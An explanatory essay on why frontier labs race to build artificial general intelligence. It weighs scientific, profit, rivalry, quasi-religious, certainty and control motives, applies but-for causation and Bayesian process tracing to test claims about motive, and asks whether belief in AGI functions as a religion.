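# Why companies race to build artificial general intelligence: science, profit, faith or control

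## The race to build AGI and the explanations offered for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. A few companies, backed by the American and Chinese governments, are competing to build one or the other first. The leading competitors in this AGI race are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Observers disagree about why the people in the race want AGI so much. Some see a scientific project, others a business, an arms race, a faith or a bid for power.

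### What counts as AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the goal of human-level machine intelligence back at least to 1955, when a group of researchers proposed the Dartmouth conference that gave the field of AI its name. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the phrase "artificial general intelligence" much later, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). There is still no agreed definition, partly because many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and each company's definition tends to follow the features of its own best model (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026).

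The best-known definition of AGI, from the charter OpenAI adopted in 2018, is commercial in its wording: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Using paid work as the measure makes the definition fairly concrete, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Other people have proposed similar tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later went to Microsoft, would give a system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. Such definitions suggest a business motive, since whoever owns a machine that does paid work can charge for it. OpenAI states a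 different purpose, however, saying its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

DeepMind's founders started from a scientific question. The company describes its long-term aim as "to solve intelligence", and it treats AGI as the more general and capable problem-solving system that would result. Legg, one of the co-founders, had earlier worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to define intelligence for any agent, human or not. They defined it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as quoted in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). They preferred the term "universal intelligence" because they thought human intelligence too limited to serve as the standard. Their definition doesn't mention jobs or money, and it suggests that the motive was curiosity about what intelligence is.

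A third approach tries to be neutral. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions and case studies of AGI, the oldest from the 1950s, and then proposed a scale. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, one axis ranks how well a system performs, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones, which can also do things like learn new skills. The scale measures what a system achieves, not how, so it doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thinking. It also leaves out physical tasks. A system could therefore reach the top of the scale and still fail the test once proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

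Morris and colleagues define AGI in order to measure progress and assess risk. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that anyone can define it neutrally, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and praises. Anyone who chooses which abilities count as intelligence is therefore judging which abilities matter. Morris and colleagues reject purely economic tests because people value things besides money, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this is also a value judgement.

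Opponents of AGI also define it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads the three letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He says existing systems might have one or two of these properties at a high level, while AGI would combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre argues that this combination would allow companies to replace people wholesale. His definition thus suggests that the reasons for building AGI are to replace human labour and to gain power over whatever people now control.

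Whether AGI already exists also depends on the definition. *Pathways to AGI* recounts that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. One reason she gave is that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. That would not be enough for someone whose definition requires a machine that does most human jobs, or a visible jump in the growth of the whole economy.

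### Who is racing

Legg, Suleyman and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders included Sam Altman, who now runs it, and Elon Musk, who later sued it unsuccessfully for straying from its original mission. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's former leaders formed Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February 2026. Aguirre notes that the founders of all four labs set them up specifically to develop AGI.

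The larger technology companies already had other businesses when they took up AGI. Microsoft entered through OpenAI, in which it first invested in 2019. It has since put in $13.8 billion and owns 27% of the stock, Fortune (2026) reported. The investment let Microsoft build its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's technology. Google had owned DeepMind for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it developed its Gemini assistant in response to the threat from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in January 2024 that it too meant to build general intelligence. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek has named AGI as its aim since it started in 2023, and the retail and cloud company Alibaba declared AGI its main objective in early 2025.

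OpenAI's leaders expected a race before most of these companies had joined it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of the company's aims, does not repeat the promise. Altman expects instead that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

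### The scale of the race at the end of 2026

Five American companies expect to put up to $828 billion into capital investment in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, breaks the sum down as follows:

| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
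| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | up to $88 billion |

For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. The $828 billion is the companies' whole capital budget, so it overstates what they spend on AI. Nobody has published how much of the AI spending is for AGI rather than products already on sale. Even so, the investment is straining finances. In the third quarter of 2026, every company in the table except Microsoft had capital spending that exceeded the cash from its operations.

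Two of the leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are much younger than these companies and depend largely on outside capital. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock market debut (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It ended the day worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The Associated Press put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in October and reported that OpenAI planned to list its own shares the following year.

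Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing by roughly 50% a quarter. Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion. Both had operating losses, and OpenAI's was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two keep their accounts differently.

OpenAI has the larger user base. In early December, the company said that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on the Chinese news site DoNews. The weekly figure was 900 million in February.

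What these people and businesses are paying for has also changed. In March 2025, Aguirre judged that general models matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks and experts in some fields, but lagged in planning, originality and continual learning. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that carry out the many steps towards a goal on their own, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Meta sells Muse, an agent for everyday tasks, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada signed up for it within about three months. At the more technical end, Pejic attributes part of a rise in Anthropic's share price around 1 December to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards.

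### Six explanations

Participants and critics have offered six main explanations for all this effort.

- Scientific curiosity: researchers want to know what intelligence is, and they think that building it is the best way to find out. Many also want AGI as an instrument for the other sciences, which is the second half of DeepMind's mission, to solve intelligence "and then use that to solve everything else".
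- Profit: a system that does most paid work could take the place of employees in almost any industry, and the world's economy produces about $100 trillion a year. Companies and their investors race, on this view, because even a small share of that sum would repay what they spend.
- Rivalry: each company or government builds AGI because it expects the others to do so anyway and fears what will happen if it comes second. A participant can then keep racing even though it would prefer that everyone slowed down.
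- Quasi-religious belief: people in the field are convinced that AGI will either save humanity or destroy it, and the conviction gives them a purpose and a community much as a religion would. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to transhumanism, the movement to surpass human limits by technology, and six related movements.
- The wish for certainty: life is full of questions that people cannot settle, about illness, death, politics and the future, and AGI holds out the hope of a mind that could settle them. What attracts its builders is relief from not knowing.
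- The pursuit of control: whoever commands the most capable intelligence could command markets, armies and governments, and people build AGI in order to be the ones in command. The journalist Karen Hao makes a version of this case by comparing AI companies with empires.

These explanations are compatible. Aguirre lists four: companies want to automate labour, nations fear their rivals, enthusiasts hope to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and all participants believe that intelligence is power and that they would be its best stewards. Motives can also reinforce each other. A chief executive who sincerely expects AGI to end disease has a reason to raise money, the investors who supply it want a return, and rivals who see the investment have a new reason to hurry.

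People involved with the same AI company can have different motives. A researcher may join to work on the hardest problem in the field, while a shareholder invests for the dividends and a government offers support because it fears a foreign competitor. These motives can also change over time. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with nothing to sell, but the people who run it in 2026 answer to investors and are preparing to take it public.

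The same decision can fit several explanations. Altman admits that it may "look weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and attributes the purchases to a belief that cheap, plentiful AI would bring universal prosperity and let everyone have an excellent life. An economist might see the same purchases as a bet on future profit, a competitor as an attempt to stay ahead, and a critic as an act of faith or a grab for control.

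The builders' beliefs about AGI can motivate them whether or not those beliefs are true. Someone who works on AGI out of devotion may still be right that it is near, and purely scientific motives don't prevent a person from being wrong about what the work will lead to.

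## How a claim about motives can be tested

A motive drives the AGI race if the race would stop, slow markedly or take another form without it. We can test this by asking what would happen if the motive disappeared and as little else as possible changed. The claim that profit drives the race therefore means that companies would build AGI later, differently or not at all if nobody could make money from it. A motive can be sincere and common and still fail this test. Many researchers may find intelligence fascinating, but curiosity doesn't drive the race if the labs would build the same systems at the same speed with staff who found it dull.

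### Removing one motive

American judges apply a similar test, known as but-for causation, when they decide why an employer fired someone. The Supreme Court, in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), described it as changing "one thing at a time" to see if the outcome changes. Guha Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, objects that the Court changed two things. Two of the workers in the case were men who said their employers had fired them for being gay. The Court compared each of them with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would presumably have kept. But that woman differs from the man in sexual orientation as well as sex. The employer would probably also have fired a gay woman, who differs from him only in sex. Krishnamurthi and a co-author, Mitchell Berman, propose that when one change forces another, judges should hold fixed whatever probably motivated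 the person who made the decision. Other legal scholars dispute their choice of comparison.

The same problem comes up with AGI. Imagining that AGI would have no economic value removes the profit motive, but it also removes much of the power its owners would gain. If companies would then stop racing, either loss could be the reason. By Krishnamurthi and Berman's rule, it is better to imagine a law that caps what anyone may earn from AGI but leaves its owners in control of it. Anyone who would lose interest under such a cap was motivated by profit.

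The answer also depends on the date. Without the hope of profit, OpenAI might have acted much the same in its early nonprofit days, but in 2026 it could hardly pay for its computing power. Conversely, a motive that was necessary to start the race may no longer be necessary to keep it going.

### Whose motive it is

The race has participants at four levels: founders, staff, firms, and the investors and states behind them. Founders choose the goal and decide who will control the company. Staff choose where to work, and the few who know how to train the largest models can slow a lab down by leaving. A firm has goals only in a practical sense, set by its charter, contracts and pay scheme. Investors supply capital, and states can add public money or obstruct the firms.

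How much a motive affects a lab depends largely on how easily the people who hold it can be replaced. If one investor sells shares for reasons of conscience, another buys them at nearly the same price and the lab carries on, but if investors as a group stopped expecting a return, the lab would run out of money. A founder is hard to replace before the company exists and easier to replace once it has customers, shareholders and rivals. So a founder's convictions might explain why a lab exists but little of what it does ten years later.

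Profit can matter to a firm without motivating anyone in it. A lab whose staff were all indifferent to money would still have to pay for chips and electricity and satisfy whoever funded it.

Evidence about the motives of one person or group therefore supports a claim about another, or about the company as a whole, only if something connects the two. A founder's expectation that AGI will abolish death is no evidence of why people bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026. That belief would affect the company's conduct, though, if the founder had enough votes to overrule the other shareholders, or if key engineers shared it and would leave a company that abandoned it.

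### When two motives would each be enough

The counterfactual, or "but-for", test goes wrong when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates this with a firing squad in which Alice shoots Ben through the heart at the same moment that Cynthia shoots him through the brain. Ben would have died even if one of them had missed, so by this test neither of them killed him.

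Profit and rivalry might each be enough to sustain the race. Investors might fund AGI for the returns even if no government feared a foreign competitor, and governments might fund it out of fear even if no investor expected a return. The race would then survive the loss of either motive, so a test that removes one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither drives it. One remedy is to remove both together. If the race then stops, the two motives jointly drive it, and each is a backup for the other. Another is to describe the outcome more exactly. A race funded only by governments would probably produce fewer consumer chatbots and more secret military systems, so removing profit would change the form of the race even if it didn't end it.

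Events also often have more than one necessary cause. In *Bostock* the Court gave the example of a car crash that happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either driver had behaved properly. If the race needed believers to start the labs and investors to pay for them, then faith and profit were both necessary, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the race each one explains.

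Critics can easily show that a motive was present without showing that it made a difference. The Supreme Court separated the two in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), in which Doyle sued a school board for punishing constitutionally protected speech. The Court unanimously held that Doyle first had to show that the speech was a substantial factor in the board's decision. The board could then win by showing that it would have made the same decision even without the speech. A critic who documents quasi-religious beliefs among AGI's founders has done what the Court asked of Doyle, but the labs' defenders can still reply that any well-funded company would have built the same models.

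### Words and conduct

A stated motive is the reason a person or company gives for their actions. A revealed motive is the reason an observer infers from how they act when their goals conflict. Evidence for both comes from several kinds of sources, all with weaknesses.

Public statements are the easiest evidence of motive to find. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used published material to catalogue 72 projects, including OpenAI and DeepMind. More than half said they wanted to benefit humanity, and the next most common stated aim was knowledge. Many meant to sell AGI as a product, but few of these named profit as a goal. An earlier edition, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), covered 45 projects and found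 that the aim of benefiting humanity was stated largely by companies and the aim of knowledge largely by academics. This difference seems more likely to come from what each kind of institution considers a respectable aim than from companies attracting more philanthropic people than universities do.

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that motives are the reasons people give for their own actions and attribute to others, rather than something inside a person that words bring to the surface. He held that each type of situation has its own vocabulary of accepted motives. On this view, a mission statement is evidence about the audience as much as about the speaker. It can still have effects. Elon Musk could sue OpenAI for abandoning its mission only because OpenAI had announced one.

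According to *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), sociologists who invoked Mills came to study talk about motives and neglected what actions mean to the people who perform them. An analyst of AGI companies can make the same mistake. If talk of saving humanity appeals to recruits, that explains why founders talk that way, but it doesn't show whether they mean it.

Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that what people say is a poor guide to what they do. They call inferring conduct from talk the attitudinal fallacy. In one of their main examples, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States in the 1930s with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, they were turned away only once. Six months later LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. Jerolmack and Khan also describe a study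 by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian in which employers' survey answers implied that they would call back 61.7% of black applicants with a criminal record. When such applicants applied, the employers called back 14.7%.

LaPiere's proprietors behaved better than they talked and the employers behaved worse, so this research doesn't support assuming that the hidden motive is the uglier one. Talk is also sometimes a good guide to behaviour. Jerolmack and Khan note that in studies of voting, the measured consistency between attitudes and behaviour runs as high as 0.85, and they accept that words can stand in for conduct once someone has shown that they predict it. In *Reassessing the Problem*, Cerulo (2014) thought their critique still needed moderating.

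Private records, such as the emails between OpenAI's founders that came out in Musk's lawsuit, have the advantage of not being written for the public, but their writers were often trying to persuade the recipient. Lawyers also choose which messages to put before a court. And there may be no single true motive to find. Jerolmack and Khan quote an older example of a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she hadn't planned for while shopping with a friend she competes with. She need not have lied to the interviewer, and a founder could likewise be sincere when writing about humanity one day and about beating Google the next.

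Choices between conflicting goals are better evidence of motive, since the person has to give something up. Such choices are rare, and many set one goal against several others at once. For example, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safer project if one came close to AGI. A company that kept this promise would lose money, prestige and control. If it broke the promise, outsiders would learn that it cared about at least one of these more than about its word, but not which one.

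Career and spending decisions can also fit several motives at once, which makes them weaker evidence for any one of them. An engineer who resigns over safety and forfeits valuable shares has given good evidence of caring about safety. But someone who joins a frontier lab may get a high salary, enormous computers, admired colleagues and a mission all at once. Large spending shows that a company expects AI to be worth a lot to it, but not whether it expects that value to come from revenue, discoveries or being ahead.

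### What each explanation predicts

A single act usually fits several motives, so it helps to write down in advance what each explanation predicts. The table shows how an imaginary lab would behave if it acted on one motive alone. The entries are deductions from the explanations, and real labs have mixed motives.

| Explanation | Publishing | Product choice | Safety spending | After a failed forecast | Sharing power |
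|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific curiosity | Publishes methods, including failures | Builds what answers open questions, even if it won't sell | Studies how models work | Revises the theory or tries another method | Shares data and tools, but competes for credit |
| Profit | Publishes only what attracts customers or staff | Builds what earns most | Spends enough to satisfy customers and regulators | Cuts spending or changes products | Gives up control if the price is right |
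| Rivalry | Hides whatever would help a competitor | Copies or outdoes the leader | Spends more only if rivals must too | Slows down only if rivals do | Accepts limits that bind everyone and that it can verify |
| Quasi-religious belief | Spreads the message, but may hide methods it thinks dangerous | Puts AGI ahead of more profitable narrow products | Spends heavily if it expects doom, little if it expects salvation | Sets a new date and keeps the expectation | Trusts fellow believers over outsiders |
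| Wish for certainty | No clear prediction | Builds systems that predict and advise | Pays most for reliable answers | Looks for another confident forecast | Defers to the machine if it seems trustworthy |
| Pursuit of control | Hides methods and chooses who gets access | Builds what others will depend on | Makes sure the system obeys its owner | Continues while the work still brings leverage | Keeps votes and vetoes even at a high cost |

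Publishing habits distinguish science from most other motives, but they don't separate profit, rivalry and control, because a lab driven by any of these would keep secrets. Willingness to share power separates those three better. A founder who only wants money should sell control for a high enough offer, and one who only fears competitors should welcome a treaty that restrains them. A founder who wants to be in command should refuse both.

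The certainty explanation has the vaguest row, and its supporters would need to say more before anyone could test it against what labs do. Faith and control carry a related danger, because a determined critic can make almost any behaviour fit them. Such a critic could say that a lab publishes to recruit converts, and that it stops publishing to guard its power. A lab's action doesn't support an explanation that would have fitted the opposite action equally well.

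### A worked example

Suppose a lab that used to publish its methods stops doing so, as some frontier labs have. How much should that change an observer's mind about its motives? Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, show how to answer such questions about a single historical case with Bayes' rule. For two explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

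P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence. The right side is the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true.

Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an explanation with named rivals rather than with its negation. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger. It is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. "Not A" covers both possibilities, so nobody can say how likely the glove was to be there if A is innocent without saying who else might have done it.

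For the lab, take science, profit and control as the only candidates and start with equal probabilities. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of ending publication if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| Profit | 33% | 60% | 43% |
| Control | 33% | 70% | 50% |

Secrecy raises the odds of profit against science from 1:1 to 6:1. It raises the odds of control against profit only from 1:1 to 7:6, which is too little to matter when the inputs are guesses. Secrecy is therefore evidence against a scientific motive, but it does little to show that a lab seeks domination rather than profit.

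Different evidence would distinguish profit from control. Suppose the founders then turn down a much better financial offer because it would cost them their voting majority, and we estimate the chance of this at 10% if they want profit, 60% if they want control and 20% if they want scientific knowledge. The probabilities become 84% for control, 12% for profit and 4% for science. Fairfield and Charman point out that we must estimate each new likelihood taking the earlier evidence as given. If both decisions followed from the same legal advice, for example, treating them as independent would count one fact twice.

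The result also depends on why the lab stopped. If it feared that terrorists would use its methods, a scientifically motivated lab might well have stopped too. Raising the chance that such a lab would stop from 10% to 40% gives the science motive a 24% probability after the first piece of evidence, and the odds of profit against science fall from 6:1 to 3:2.

Treating the motives as exclusive is a simplification. Fairfield and Charman handle mixed motives with a graded set of hypotheses. For presidents who abandon protectionist policies, they use five, ranging from predominantly serving voters, through a roughly equal mixture, to predominantly enriching themselves. One could do the same with profit and control, though someone would have to decide what "mostly profit" means. Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence always involves a good deal of arbitrariness.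 The method is most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who reach different conclusions about a lab can find out whether they started from different assumptions about its founders or interpreted the same decision differently.

### Bad motives and true beliefs

Even if the evidence showed that faith or greed drives the race, it wouldn't follow that AGI is impossible, distant or harmless. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of it Bulverism in an essay that first appeared in 1941, according to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

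The essay, in Lewis's collection *God in the Dock*, names the vice after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, he hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, only to assume that the opponent is wrong and explain how the error came about.

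Lewis's main counterexample is a bank balance. Suppose Lewis does the accounts and concludes that there is plenty of money in the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can settle the matter only by checking the arithmetic, not by studying Lewis's psychology. The wish may help to explain a mistake, but it is irrelevant if the sum is right. Lewis adds that both sides of any dispute can attribute the other's view to a motive. An AGI sceptic can say that researchers expect AGI because they long for immortality or stock options, and the researchers can answer that the sceptic denies it out of fear for their career, but neither claim is evidence about AGI.

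Hypocrisy doesn't refute a belief either. In another essay in the book, Lewis says that only a fool would ignore a doctor's warning about alcohol because the doctor drinks. People who warn that AGI could kill everyone while working to build it may be inconsistent or insincere, but AGI could still be that dangerous.

A good reply to Lewis is that the friend can check the sum because the accounts are available, but outsiders often can't check what a lab says about its unreleased models. They must then decide how much to trust the lab, and the speaker's motives are relevant because they affect how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a disinterested expert has an 80% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The announcement multiplies the odds that AGI is near by four. If a chief executive who is raising money has a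 90% chance of announcing it when it's true and a 75% chance when it isn't, the announcement multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The executive's motive removes most of the statement's value as evidence, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely than it was before the executive spoke.

By the same reasoning, statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. A company that reports a dangerous flaw in a product it wants to sell is more believable than one that reports finding none.

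Motives also matter when deciding who should have power over AGI, because the decision depends on what people will do once nobody can easily stop them. Fitzgerald and colleagues worried that the growing number of corporate projects might put profit ahead of safety and the public interest. That worry would be reasonable even if all of those companies were right about when AGI will arrive and what it will be able to do, since someone could accept a founder's forecast and still not want that founder to control AGI.

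## Whether belief in AGI counts as religious

Karen Hao calls the movements around AGI "quasi-religious", and several scholars of religion have drawn the same comparison. Judging this comparison requires a definition of religion, and scholars have proposed two main kinds. Substantive definitions identify a religion by what people believe in, such as gods or the supernatural, while functional definitions identify it by what it does for people, such as giving ultimate meaning or binding a community.

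### Definitions by content and by function

The best-known substantive definition of religion is "belief in spiritual beings", which the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor proposed in 1871. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, Tylor was arguing against Europeans who thought some peoples too primitive to have a religion. His definition still excludes traditions that most people call religions. Melford Spiro, who used a version of it, concluded that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion, and he did not consider this an insult.

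Clifford Geertz, another anthropologist, set a broader test in 1973. Geertz defined a religion as a system of symbols about the nature of things that shapes how people behave. Ritual helps them experience that system as real. A religion needs no gods, but its symbols must refer to "a general order of existence", such as karma or the Dao. Geertz considered even the most intense devotion secular if it did not refer to such an order.

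Functional definitions drop this requirement. In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. The encyclopedia article *Religion* quotes his conclusion that religion "must be an eminently collective thing". In 1957 the theologian Paul Tillich instead proposed a test for the individual, "ultimate concern", meaning the dominant concern around which a person organises their other values.

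By Tylor's definition, belief in AGI isn't religious, because AGI would be a machine. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack has proposed the term "superempirical" for religious realities, meaning that nobody can observe them and nothing observable produced them. Even a godlike superintelligence that could outthink all of humanity would not qualify, because engineers would have built it using a data centre.

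Belief in AGI has mixed results on Geertz's test. Someone who expects AGI to automate office work has no particular view of the order of existence, but the roboticist Hans Moravec has one that covers the whole of reality. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, he imagines a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun, "converting non-life into mind", until perhaps the entire universe thinks. Geertz would also look for rituals that make this view feel true, and there is little evidence of those.

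The result of Durkheim's test depends on the group, and the AI industry as a whole is not a single moral community. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao describes constant clashes at OpenAI between "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Either faction might pass on its own, as two rival churches would. Tillich's test has to be applied person by person, since an engineer who chooses a career, a city and friends based on when they expect AGI to arrive has an ultimate concern that a colleague working for the salary does not share.

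The same four tests give these results for some other causes that people devote themselves to:

| | Tylor | Geertz | Durkheim | Tillich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in AGI | No | Only the cosmic versions | Some close-knit groups | Some individuals |
| Marxism | No | No | Yes, within a party | Committed members |
| Nationalism | No | No | Yes | Many people in wartime |
| Football fandom | No | No | Yes, among regular supporters | A few supporters |
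| The Apollo programme | No | No | Perhaps, among its staff | Some of its staff |

Functional definitions count many secular movements and interests as religions. The scholar Trevor Ling thought the literature on Marxism as a religion was too large to set aside easily, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists writers who treat capitalism, celebrity, white supremacy and anti-racism as religions. These definitions also exclude some behaviour that involves spirits. A Thai villager who wears an amulet and avoids the forest for fear of malevolent spirits is practising magic rather than religion by Durkheim's definition, and has only an everyday concern by Tillich's.

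Apollo is the closest of these cases to AGI, since it was also an enormously expensive technical project with a goal that many people found inspiring. The historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* covers space exploration in a chapter called "The Ascent of the Saints", directly before the chapter on AI. Apollo still put astronauts on the Moon, so a project can do for its engineers what a religion does and also rest on sound engineering. Classing belief in AGI as a functional religion is therefore no evidence about whether AGI is feasible.

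### The argument from resemblance

Most critics start from a likeness between AGI and religion rather than from a definition. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Talk about AGI is full of salvation, apocalypse, prophets, conversion and immortality.
2. These are marks of religion.
3. A belief system with enough marks of religion does for its believers what a religion does.
4. So belief in AGI works as a religion.

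Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gives the most careful support for the opening premise in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI. The main examples are by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the singularity, a predicted point after which machines improve themselves so fast that the future cannot be foreseen.

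Geraci and Robinson find the same structure in the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil as in the Book of Revelation and Jewish texts such as 4 Ezra. Moravec and Kurzweil treat the mind as separable from the body, as software is from hardware. They are frustrated that biological brains learn slowly and die. They expect evolution to produce a glorious world of computation, which Moravec calls the Mind Fire, and they expect humans to enter it after escaping their mortal bodies.

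The match is close for these two authors but much looser for the companies in the race. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and mentions neither heaven nor a new body. The anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, quoted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), places the "magical thinking" about AGI in the popular imagination, which is not the same as the beliefs of the people who train models.

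Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, adds prophets and damnation to the list in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an essay adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*. One example, which Epstein calls "AI hell", is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationality forum LessWrong. It supposes that a future superintelligence will want to have been built sooner and will torture everyone who heard of it and didn't help build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the idea and said that it had psychologically damaged some readers. Those readers evidently took the threat seriously, but religions don't usually ban their own doctrines, so the ban suggests that the forum didn't treat the idea as one.

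Conversion has the least support of the five marks of religion, because OpenAI came closer to recruiting believers than to converting people. According to Hao, the company took up AGI when most scientists looked down on the term, and it absorbed a small group of people who already believed in AGI.

Only some religions have these features. Confucianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the standard examples of religion, does not centre on a coming apocalypse. Geraci told AI and Faith that the match was with "particularly Protestant Christian visions of history and salvation". The evidence therefore shows only that some AGI talk looks like a certain kind of Christianity.

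The third premise is the weakest because it moves from the content of a belief to its role in a person's life, with no explanation of how the two are connected. Someone can enjoy reading Kurzweil and still organise their life around their children. Epstein offers a possible connection. He thinks people evolved these patterns of thought to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that tech culture reuses them for the same purpose. Researchers could test this psychological hypothesis, for example by asking whether engineers who expect AGI soon fear death less than colleagues who don't.

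Noble doesn't need that premise, because he relies on history. In his 1997 book, he argues that Western technology and Christianity developed together, so the technological enterprise is still full of religious belief. He means this "literally and historically", as quoted in The Frailest Thing, and denies that technology merely evokes religious emotions or has become a substitute faith. Noble starts around the year 1000, with monks who combined piety and mechanical invention, and continues through Francis Bacon to the twentieth century. The modern part of the book covers nuclear weapons, space exploration, AI and genetic engineering, which a review at Openflows calls "technologies of transcendence" because they promise an escape from the limits of the body.

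In the AI chapter, Noble finds a recurring interest in disembodied intelligence as a step towards personal immortality. His examples include the logician George Boole, Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Moravec. The physicist and computer scientist Edward Fredkin taught university courses on "saving the world" and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Religion of Technology* quotes Noble as writing that AI advocates "wax eloquent about the possibilities of machine-based immortality and resurrection".

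Hao calls belief in AGI quasi-religious for another reason. She told Democracy Now! that there is no scientific evidence that anyone can develop AGI, so the conviction that it is coming soon rests purely on belief. When she asked one researcher how AGI would feed people who have no food, he wasn't sure, but thought it could give the middle class more economic opportunity. She asked how, and he suggested cash payouts from the trillions of dollars that AGI would create. Hao concluded that such reasoning doesn't hold up when tested.

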